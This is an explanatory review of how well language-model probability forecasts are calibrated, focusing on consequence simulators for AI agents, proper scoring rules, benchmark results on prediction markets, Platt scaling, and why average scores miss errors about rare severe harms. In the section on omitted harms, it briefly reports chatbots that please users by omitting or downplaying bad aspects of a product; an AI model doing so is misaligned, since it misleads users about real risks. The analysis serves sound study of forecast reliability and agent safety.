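# Overconfidence and neglect of rare severe outcomes in language-model forecasts of consequences

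## What is a consequence forecast, and when are its probabilities right?

A consequence forecast is a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a particular action or follows a particular piece of advice. People make these forecasts all the time, mostly without numbers, as a surgeon does before an operation or an engineer does before a software release. Developers now also use language models to make them. The model takes a description of the situation and the proposed action and writes a prediction of what will happen, often with a probability. A language model used this way is a consequence simulator (much of the technical literature says "world model" or "forward model"), and each account of events it samples is a rollout.

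Some systems use the forecast only as advice. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let software agents consult a simulator about an action and then decide whether to keep or change it. They compared this with a setting in which a gate uses the forecast to block disallowed actions and checks each revised version again. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that withholds any action that would change the state of its environment until it has tested for observable facts that would show the action to be wrong. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a planner also uses forecasts to choose an action. It simulates every candidate, discards those whose predicted course breaks a safety condition, and picks the remaining one with the highest predicted value.

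Developers can also use forecasts to score a model's behaviour during training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated what happened after a chatbot gave advice, then showed the outcome to an evaluator, who rated the advice. In all these uses, a wrong forecast can lead to bad actions as well as mislead a reader. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that a search for the action with the best predicted outcome tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

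### A small error that reverses a decision

Suppose a firm has to migrate a database. It can make a backup first, which is slow but safe and has a value of +3 in some convenient unit. Or it can take a shortcut without a backup. The shortcut yields +10 with probability 99%, and with probability 1% the firm loses its data, at a value of −1,500. The expected value of the shortcut is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,500) = 9.9 − 15 = −5.1

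so the firm should make the backup. Now let a consequence simulator put the chance of data loss at 0.1%. Its estimate is

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,500) = 9.99 − 1.5 = +8.49

and it recommends the shortcut. The forecast is off by less than one percentage point and the decision is reversed.

The simulator did not need to be precise here. The shortcut beats the backup only if the chance of loss is below 7/1,510, or about 0.46%, so an estimate of 0.8% or 3% would have led to the right choice. Because the good and bad outcomes lie 1,510 units apart, an error of 0.9 percentage points shifts the expected value by about 13.6 units whether the chance of loss is low or high. Errors about rare harms are easy to miss because the right and wrong forecasts both sound like "almost certainly fine".

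### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Write p for the stated probability and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. Calibration then requires, for every value q,

P(Y = 1 | p = q) = q

- 100 events at a stated 0.7, of which 70 happen: calibrated.
- 100 events at a stated 0.7, of which 50 happen: a gap of 0.20.

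A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Few forecasts state exactly the same probability, so the analyst groups similar ones into bins. The table below gives the points of one such diagram for Claude Opus 4.5. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked the model for the probability of "yes" on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market.

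| Stated probability of "yes" | Mean stated | Share that resolved "yes" | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.054 | 0.194 | 36 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0.151 | 0.188 | 32 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.248 | 0.333 | 42 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.359 | 0.355 | 31 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.439 | 0.333 | 36 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.566 | 0.353 | 34 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.641 | 0.724 | 29 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.751 | 0.542 | 24 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.854 | 0.688 | 16 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.946 | 0.700 | 20 |

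(Nel labels the third column "accuracy", but its weighted average is about 40%, which is the share of questions that resolved "yes". The column therefore holds event frequencies.)

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin b, take the gap between the observed frequency o_b and the mean stated probability p_b, ignore its sign, and weight it by the bin's share of all N forecasts:

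ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

- The top bin contributes 20/300 × |0.700 − 0.946| = 0.016.
- All ten bins together give 0.120.

A consequence forecast should give the probability that an event will happen. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration for classifiers, whose probabilities express confidence that the chosen answer is correct. A model can give one kind of probability when asked for the other. Nel's prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh gave a figure below 50% on only one of 300 questions. If these figures were probabilities of "yes" and its answers matched them, it would have been right about 40% of the time, but Nel reports 65.3% accuracy. Very probably, the model often answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that "no". If so, part of its measured miscalibration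 comes from a misread instruction.

### Two scores for single forecasts

ECE needs a whole set of forecasts. The Brier score and the log score apply to each forecast separately, and the evaluator then averages them. In both, lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (p − Y)²

- Forecast 0.8, event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
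- Forecast 0.8, event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

- Forecast 0.8, event happens: −ln 0.8 = 0.22.
- Forecast 0.8, event does not happen: −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

The meteorologist who introduced the Brier score, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not play. (He summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those of the formula above.) Scores with this property are proper scoring rules: their expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true belief. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is

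q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only p = q makes the first term vanish. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list both scores as strictly proper, meaning that no other report does equally well.

Proper scores penalize errors differently. The Brier score never exceeds 1, while the log score grows without limit as the probability assigned to the event that happened approaches zero. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to fit the purpose. Neither the Brier score nor the log score takes into account how bad the event is, such as the −1,500 in the database example. This is one reason a forecaster can have a good average score and still make bad errors about rare harms.

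### Calibrated and useless

Brier's paper contains ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts could not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. On the binary form of the Brier score, where lower is better, the constant forecast would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.095.

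The Brier score combines both qualities, and it is possible to pull them apart. With w_k for the share of forecasts in bin k, q_k for the frequency of the event there, and ȳ for the overall frequency, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives

Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, reliability, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, resolution, is the credit for sorting events into groups with different frequencies. The last term depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. For the table above, the formula gives roughly 0.020 − 0.034 + 0.241 = 0.227, which is the Brier score that Nel reports for the model.

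Someone who answered "40%" to all 300 questions would have had an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.24. The model's ECE is much worse than that, and its Brier score is slightly better. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) warns that a lower ECE does not imply a lower Brier score in general, so some evaluations report both calibration and discrimination. For example, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) pairs a calibration error with AUROC, which measures whether the forecaster ranks true cases above false ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns.

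The firm benefits from discrimination, the simulator's ability to tell safe shortcuts from risky ones. Suppose half of the firm's databases have an automatic copy elsewhere, so the shortcut carries no risk, and the risk for the other half is 2%. A simulator that assigns a 1% risk to every shortcut is calibrated, but the firm then always makes the backup and gets +3. With a simulator that can tell the two kinds of database apart, the firm can take the shortcut where it is safe and make the backup for the rest, for an average of (10 + 3)/2 = +6.5. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states the aim as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

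### Overconfidence, about events and about ranges

Overconfidence about an event means stating a probability nearer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify. The last row of Nel's table, with 95% stated and 70% observed, is a plain case. The low end is easier to overlook, because a tiny probability of harm does not sound like a boast. Yet "0.1% chance of data loss" is the same claim as "99.9% certain that the data are safe". The opposite error is hedging, stating probabilities nearer to 50% than the outcomes justify. A simulator that hedged and put the data loss at 5% would miss the truth by four percentage points, far more than the overconfident one, and would still recommend the backup. (It would also turn down shortcuts that were worth taking.)

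A forecast can also be overconfident about a quantity. A simulator might predict with 90% confidence that the database will be down for two to four hours. If the true figure falls outside such ranges four times in ten, the ranges are too narrow. Narrow ranges leave out severe outcomes, such as a week-long outage when the range ends at four hours.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. Eleven models were asked to estimate a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and to give the probability that the estimate would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. American life tables supplied the correct probabilities. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the correct figure was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.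 The same models were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones. ECE cannot show this difference because it ignores whether each gap is positive or negative, so the paper also reports mean confidence minus accuracy. In that measure, errors in opposite directions cancel.

### Harms that get too little weight and harms that never appear

The simulator in the database example underweighted data loss by giving it a probability of 0.1%. If it had predicted a faster migration and a short interruption but left out data loss entirely, the error would have been omission, and the shortcut would have kept its full +10. Liang and colleagues describe a similar pair of faults in chatbots that please their users by "omitting or downplaying bad aspects" of a product.

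The firm makes the same mistake whether the simulator underweights a harm or omits it, but the repairs differ. Records of past outcomes can correct underweighting. In histogram binning, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues describe, the analyst replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency of events in its bin. If losses that the simulator puts at 0.1% happen 1% of the time, the firm can read "0.1%" as "1%". An omitted harm has no probability to correct, so the firm first has to identify it through a different prompt, a checklist, more rollouts, or a search for ways in which the action could prove wrong. Identifying the harm does not by itself correct its weight, since a simulator prompted to consider data loss may still assign it a probability of one in a thousand.

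Omissions also tend to escape measurement. Calibration data include only events to which a forecaster gave a probability, so they leave out any harm that nobody named. The log-score penalty for giving zero probability to an event that happens is unbounded, but it applies only if someone asked about that event. However, a harm's absence from a few rollouts is weak evidence that the simulator would never mention it. If a simulator includes data loss in one rollout in a hundred, twenty independent rollouts will contain no data loss about 82% of the time.

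### One event, and the path not taken

Suppose the firm takes the shortcut and loses no data. This outcome had a probability of 99% if the true risk was 1%, and 99.9% if it was 0.1%, so it is almost no evidence about which forecast was right. A data loss would be evidence against the lower figure but would not refute it, since events with a probability of 0.1% do happen. Only a series of forecasts can settle the question. The forecasts can be about different events, because calibration is measured across all events to which the forecaster gave a similar probability.

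Checking forecasts of rare harms takes a long series of cases. If the true risk is 1% per shortcut, a hundred independent shortcuts have a 37% chance of passing without a loss. If the risk is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. For 300 shortcuts the chances are 5% and 74%, and only around that point is a record without losses strong evidence against the 1% risk. Pooling unlike events reaches such numbers sooner, but good forecasts about trivial matters can then mask bad ones about serious matters, and a bin that runs from 0 to 10% groups the right forecast with the disastrous one.

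A forecast about an action is even harder to check, because it is conditional. If the firm makes the backup, nobody observes what the shortcut would have done, so the prediction about the shortcut cannot be checked. When the simulator can block actions, outcomes are missing systematically, because the actions it predicts to be dangerous do not run. The record then includes its misses but not its false alarms. Zhao and colleagues tested predictions against recorded runs and took the correct labels from what happened next in each recording, so they had labels only for the actions the agent took.

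The paths that people do take are also a biased sample. If engineers use the shortcut only on small databases that they know well, the records will show few losses, and a simulator can be calibrated on those records but badly wrong about the large database. The firm wants to know what would happen if it took the shortcut here, which may differ from what usually happened when someone took it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* addresses this inside the simulation with a wrapper around the model. The wrapper predicts the next state as if nobody had acted, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the prediction from there. Comparing results with and without the wrapper separates errors about the action itself from errors about how the world develops afterwards.

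With software, one can sometimes check more directly by copying the system and trying the action on the copy. Zhao and colleagues did this for each candidate action, but safety violations still occurred later in the full runs, because testing one step does not cover the steps the agent takes next. Rare losses are also hard to catch this way. To have a 95% chance of seeing a loss with a 1% probability even once, the firm would have to try the shortcut on about 300 copies, making sure that whatever causes the loss varies between them.

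## How well do language models' probabilities for real events match what happens?

Most tests of language-model forecasts use questions about public events, such as whether a candidate will win an election or whether a share price will pass some level by a given date. The questions often come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as a probability, and the market's settlement supplies the outcome. Whether the event happens does not depend on the forecast, so these tests avoid the missing outcomes that affected the firm with the database. However, the questions are generally not about what would follow from a particular action, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence about a consequence simulator.

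Models had different information in each published test and did not always return the same kind of number, which may be why the results seem to contradict each other. Every model was overconfident in one test, calibration errors were small in another, and models hedged in a third. The best systems have come close to elite human forecasters on a leading benchmark.

### Forecasts from the question alone

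Nel tested five models on KalshiBench, the set of 300 Kalshi questions behind the reliability table above. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the stated end of every model's training data, and the models saw only each question and its resolution rules. ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh. Only Claude had a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate, the 40% of questions that resolved "yes". Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2-XHigh wrote by far the most and had the highest ECE.

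The ECE figures need care, because GPT-5.2 was probably not the only model to misread the request for a probability of "yes". A model that follows this instruction should give 50% or more about as often as it answers "yes". Nel's tables make it possible to compare the two counts:

| Model | ECE | "Yes" answers | Figures of 50% or more | Mean confidence in own answer | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
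| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 72 | 180 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.395 | 69 | 299 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

Claude gave probabilities of 50% or more about as often as it answered "yes". The other four models did so at least two and a half times as often as they answered "yes", which suggests that all four often gave their confidence in a "no" instead of the probability of a "yes". Expected calibration error (ECE) counts a confident, correct "no" reported this way as a large error, so the differences in ECE partly measure how well each model followed the instruction.

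The last two columns avoid this problem, because they count both a "no" with 90% and a "no" with 10% as 90% confidence in "no". All five models are still overconfident on this measure, by 4.5 to 16 percentage points, with the largest gap for Qwen3-235B. If all of GPT-5.2's figures are read as confidence in its own answer, a rough calculation from Nel's averages puts its Brier score at about 0.25, close to the base rate's 0.24, rather than the 0.433 Nel reports. So the overconfidence looks real but much smaller than the ECE figures suggest. The test gives little evidence about the effect of reasoning, since Nel did not run the same model with and without it.

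*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, in which six models saw only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. Half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025, a split meant to separate memory from forecasting. On the later half, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for the base rate. The other two models were smaller open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The 32-billion-parameter model was not statistically distinguishable from the base rate, and the 7-billion-parameter model was worse. Newer Claude versions did not improve on older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

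Li and colleagues also split the Brier score of Claude Opus into the components described earlier. The reliability term was 0.023 on the older questions and 0.012 on the newer ones, while resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The model was therefore better calibrated on the newer questions, which concerned events it could not have read about, but worse at discriminating between those events. A forecaster that stays near the base rate when it knows little would be expected to show this pattern. The errors of the four Claude models were also more alike on the newer questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 against 0.53 on the older ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models all tend to hedge toward the base rate.

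Without news, the better models' forecasts are only slightly more informative than the base rate. The same may be true of a consequence simulator that sees only a short description of an action. Its probabilities can be about right on average but do little to distinguish dangerous actions from the rest.

### News, prices and the comparison with experts

Models' probabilities seem to match outcomes better when the models are given evidence. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects questions from live markets and records forecasts before the outcomes are known. They analyzed 1,367 events, giving every model the same recent news, found by a search agent, and the current market prices and trading volumes. They report small calibration errors for many models, though the models were slower than the markets to take in new information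 as the outcome approached.

This does not refute Nel, because the task was easier in that a model could match the market's calibration by repeating the market price. The mix of questions may also have made good calibration easier. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions, an average of 53 per event, because an event such as a basketball championship produces a separate question for each team. Since only one team can win, a forecaster who gave each of thirty teams a chance of about 3% would be well calibrated over those questions without knowing anything about basketball.

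Search makes a large difference by itself. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model each decide what to search for and then make a forecast. On 498 historical questions, search improved the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. The effect was much larger on 64 live markets that closed within days of the forecasts, where the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Answering "50%" to every question would score 0.25, so a score of 0.36 requires many confident errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that the same system can look skilled or badly overconfident depending on whether it can search for recent news.

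The historical questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, and templates generate the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The complete AIA system scored 0.1076 and the median superforecaster forecast scored 0.1110, a difference well within what chance could produce. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106. A weighted combination of the two scored 0.106, so the system contributed some information that the price lacked.

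In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values against equal accuracy are 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others, so the data do not rule out equal accuracy, but they do not establish it either. The institute acknowledges that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It also notes that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

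A further objection is that the prompts for the market questions, on which Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, include a market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post with published code, Dominus (2026) calculates that a forecaster who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.93 on the benchmark's scale, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even when they see the price, they score slightly lower than they would by copying it.

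Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than simply copying the older price would have. Cassi scored 5.67 points above that baseline and the superforecasters 4.67, and only these two entries beat the market on a test without the correction. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved questions, and they had also seen the market price.

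Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reaches a similar result with a different baseline, which uses no language model. This baseline submits the market price for market questions and a historical frequency for data-series questions. On 400 ForecastBench questions, earlier systems from Cassi and xAI were not significantly better than the baseline overall. Murphy's own system was significantly better, mainly because it did better on the data-series questions.

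Scores on forecasts made without a market price are more relevant to a simulator that has to judge a new action, because there is no market on, for example, whether a particular firm's migration will destroy its data. Parity with superforecasters is also measured by average accuracy, so it does not necessarily extend to rare events. About half of the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1, but a system can do well on these by following the price, even if it can't itself tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

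### Hedging, and a remedy that shrinks small probabilities

Alur and colleagues disagree with Nel about the direction of the error. They report that language models hedge too much, often forecasting around 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85, and 0.95 for an outcome that is practically certain. They think training on human feedback probably causes this, but they do not test that explanation. Changing the prompt did little to help, so they corrected the forecasts afterwards with Platt scaling.

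Platt scaling works on the log-odds of a forecast. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, higher forecasts have positive log-odds, and lower ones have negative log-odds. The correction multiplies this number by a constant a and converts the result back into a probability:

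ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p))

or, equivalently,

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Setting the constant a above 1 pushes every forecast away from 50%. Alur and colleagues set it to the square root of 3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. They left out the second constant in the general form of Platt scaling, which shifts all forecasts in one direction. The adjustment improved the Brier score on the 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

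The formula applies to small probabilities too, where its effect is much more drastic:

| Stated probability | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95.3% | |
| 70% | 81.3% | |
| 60% | 66.9% | |
| 10% | 2.2% | about 5 times smaller |
| 5% | 0.61% | about 8 times smaller |
| 1% | 0.035% | about 29 times smaller |
| 0.1% | 0.00064% | about 157 times smaller |

For small p the corrected value is close to p to the power 1.73, so the rarer the event, the larger the relative cut.

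In the database example, the true chance of data loss is 1%, and the shortcut is worth taking only if the chance is below about 0.46%. If the simulator correctly forecasts 1%, the correction lowers that forecast to 0.035%. The shortcut then appears to be worth +9.47, and the firm loses the protection that the original forecast gave it. The correction makes the shortcut appear worthwhile whenever the original forecast is below about 4.3%.

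The Brier score changes very little when a correction makes a small probability far too low. If the true chance is 1%, lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.035% worsens the expected score by about 0.00009. If the true chance is 85% and the forecast is a hedged 70%, the correction improves the expected score by about 0.021, which outweighs more than 200 errors of the first kind. A better average score therefore doesn't show that the correction is right for rare harms, and the data used to justify it mostly come from a different part of the probability scale.

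An example of hedging from Alur and colleagues shows why low probabilities should be treated separately. The question, from July 2024, was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model's explanation included the record's 14-year survival, but also swimmers' tendency to break records at major meets and the upcoming opening of the Paris pool. It made a small allowance for this tail risk and answered 97%. The record stood, but one outcome cannot establish whether a 3% risk was too high. The correction would have reduced the 3% to 0.24%, which is an improvement if the allowance was excessive. If the allowance was sensible, the correction removes caution that a consequence simulator needs.

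Hedging may not be peculiar to language models. Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the median superforecaster forecasts, and the best constant was 1.72, almost the same value. This may be partly because combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. If one forecaster says 99% and another says 90%, the ordinary average is 94.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 96.8%. When forecasters each have different evidence, their combined forecast should often be more confident than any individual one. Averaging loses this extra confidence, and a correction can restore some of it.

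### The same correction on other forecasts

The correction did not improve forecasts from another system, which suggests that hedging may not be a stable property of language models. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a later paper partly from the same laboratory, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested it on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search for 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Multiplying the forecasts' log-odds by the square root of 3 worsened the Brier score by 1.68%, from about 0.152 to 0.154. Averaging ten forecasts for each question improved the score by 6.57%.

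The small change from the correction is evidence against treating the constant as a general remedy, but it does not show that GPT-5.1 is overconfident. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the result. Alur and colleagues corrected a combination of several forecasts, mostly by OpenAI's o3 model, while Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts by a newer model. The newer prompt also warned the model that its score would penalize overconfidence. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

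Yuan and colleagues found that the correction also made forecasts for related questions less consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility should add up to 100%, and the correction made violations of this rule 27.8% worse. If exactly one of twenty equally likely outcomes must happen, a sound forecast gives each 5%. The correction turns every 5% into 0.61%, so the twenty probabilities add up to only about 12%. In a simulator, the outcomes might be twenty different ways a plan could go wrong, and someone who added up the corrected figures would wrongly conclude that the plan will probably go well.

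Murphy's results are similarly mixed. Platt scaling gave no clear overall gain on forecasts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5 showed small gains. The gains were larger when the prompt did not include the market price, which makes sense if seeing the price already improves the model's calibration.

Murphy's system also never submits a probability below 2% or above 98%, which has the opposite effect on rare events. With this limit, a simulator would put the chance of data loss at 2% or more for every shortcut, so the firm would always make the backup, even where the true risk was one in a million. When the true chance is below 2%, the limit worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0004. A benchmark based on average scores would therefore hardly distinguish a design that shrinks a 1% warning to 0.035% from one that raises it to 2%.

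### Why the tests disagree

Access to information explains a good part of the disagreement. The clearest signs of overconfidence come from models that had to answer from memory, as in Nel's test and a live test with search switched off. Alur and colleagues found hedging in a system that could look up the news. However, access to news does not fully explain the disagreement, because the Claude models in the Polymarket study also had no news and their reliability term was small.

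Results also depend on the number of forecasts per question, because a single answer from a language model contains a good deal of chance. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts improved the mean Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Since the Brier score penalizes large misses heavily, averaging usually helps even when all the forecasts come from the same model. Averaging also pulls forecasts away from the extremes, so one model can appear overconfident in single answers and hedged in the average. Suppose a model answers 95% half of the time and 55% the other half, for events that happen 85% of the time. Its 95% answers are overconfident, but its average answer of 75% is hedged.

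Comparing raw scores across benchmarks can also mislead, because some questions are harder to forecast than others. In Murphy's data, differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. In the Polymarket study, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.205 on sports and 0.123 on weather. Changing the mix of questions can therefore shift a model's score by more than the gap between most competing models. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes this problem, but results on elections and share prices may not apply to forecasts of a software agent's side effects, which are a quite different kind of question.

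The studies also differ in elicitation, which is how the tester obtains the probability. Nel's prompt told the models to be calibrated, but most of them apparently still confused two kinds of probability. Li and colleagues used the probability each model stated, which may not be the best forecast the model contains. Probes, small classifiers trained to read an answer from a network's internal activations, gave substantially better calibrated forecasts than the stated ones for an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for forecasting and for two other open models. The answer and confidence of such a model were also largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. If this is common, a persuasive explanation beside a forecast is weak evidence that the probability is sound. However, probes require access to a model's internal activations and training data from events with known outcomes, which are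 scarce for severe harms.

The last difference is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. Researchers often test on past events because waiting for new ones is slow, but a date filter on the search engine is not enough to keep the model from learning what happened. Alur and colleagues asked one search service for information about the fashion company Tapestry as of 21 July 2024, and the result included the share price from July 2025 because the page had a live price display. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked such information. When they removed every forecast that an automated check had flagged, the Brier score hardly changed, so leakage probably does not explain their main result. Murphy estimated that 1.5% of search results still leaked information after four layers of protection.

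Leakage can be far worse than that for a particular model. In the same framework, OpenAI's open model OSS-120b scored 0.1076 on the set of heavily traded markets, better than every other model and the market price. Alur and colleagues rejected the result after finding that 17% of the model's news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions.

Models can also learn outcomes from their training data. Li and colleagues set their boundary at June 2025 so that later questions would be new to all four Claude models, but they list a training cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the roughly 1,150 later questions that both Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 answered, about 480 resolved between the two models' cutoffs. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5 overall, so it probably gained little from the later training data, but those 480 questions were not a clean test of its forecasting.

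Leakage distorts calibration as well as accuracy. A model that has found the outcome can assign it 99% and be right nearly every time, which hides any overconfidence it would show on events whose outcomes it hasn't found. If it assigns only 90% to outcomes it has found, it appears underconfident. A correction fitted to such data would then push all its forecasts toward 0 and 1, including those for events that really are uncertain. Live tests such as Prophet Arena avoid this by using events that haven't happened yet, but researchers must wait for the events to resolve, and for rare events the wait is long.

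## Why do ordinary accuracy scores miss errors about rare outcomes?

An average score can rate a dangerous forecaster about as highly as a sound one, even when every outcome is known and nothing has leaked. In the database example, the firm made the wrong choice because the forecast put the chance of data loss at 0.1% when it was really 1%, but that error barely changes the Brier score.

### The penalty for a wrong small probability

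With q for the true chance and p for the stated one, the formula derived earlier for the expected Brier score puts the cost of the error itself at

(p − q)²

For the log score, subtracting the best possible expected score gives

q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The table applies both formulas to the migration and adds what the firm loses by acting on the forecast.

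| True chance of data loss | Stated chance | Brier penalty | Log penalty (nats) | Cost to the firm per migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.082 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.0001 | unlimited | 8.1 |

The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 60% for a true probability of 50% about 123 times more than a forecast of 0.1% for a true probability of 1%. The score depends on the distance in percentage points between the forecast and the true probability, and a forecast that is too low can miss a 1% risk by at most one point. But the first error does no harm, because the firm makes the backup at either figure, while the second loses 8.1 units, the difference between +3 for the backup and −5.1 for the shortcut.

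The log score depends on ratios as well, so its penalties for the two errors are of similar size. Its penalty for a stated probability of zero is unlimited, since the event will eventually happen. But the penalty grows slowly as the stated probability approaches zero. For a 1% risk, each further tenfold cut adds only about 0.023 nats, so a simulator that puts the risk at one in a million is penalized 0.082 nats. An evaluator who replaces stated zeros with one in a million, to keep the average finite, also caps the penalty for this risk at 0.082 nats.

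### A correct incentive that is too weak

Both scores are strictly proper, so stating 1% is still the best policy when the chance is 1%, but that doesn't determine how much worse other forecasts score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 100 concern harms with a 1% chance. One model correctly states 1% for all 100 and is off by 3 percentage points on each of the other 900. A second model states 0.1% for every harm. It matches the first model's Brier score if it is off by 2.985 points on each of the other 900 instead of 3. A developer who chooses by average score could therefore easily pick the second model.

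Chance differences between models' scores are also much larger than the penalty for underestimating a rare harm. Suppose an ordinary question has a true chance of 55%, and one model forecasts 50% while another forecasts 60%. Their expected Brier scores are equal, but on any single question their scores differ by 0.09 or 0.11, depending on the outcome. If each such question is paired with one about a harm with a true chance of 1%, which one model puts at 1% and the other at 0.1%, it would take nearly six million pairs for the expected difference in average score to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance. With the harm questions alone, it would take about 1,900 questions.

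Training on the Brier score has the same weakness. If a network outputs log-odds, training changes them in proportion to the score's slope with respect to them. For the expected Brier score, this slope is 2(p − q)p(1 − p), which is about 2,700 times steeper for the 60% error than for the 0.1% error. For the log score, the slope is p − q, and the ratio falls to 11. The log score is therefore better for training a forecaster on rare events.

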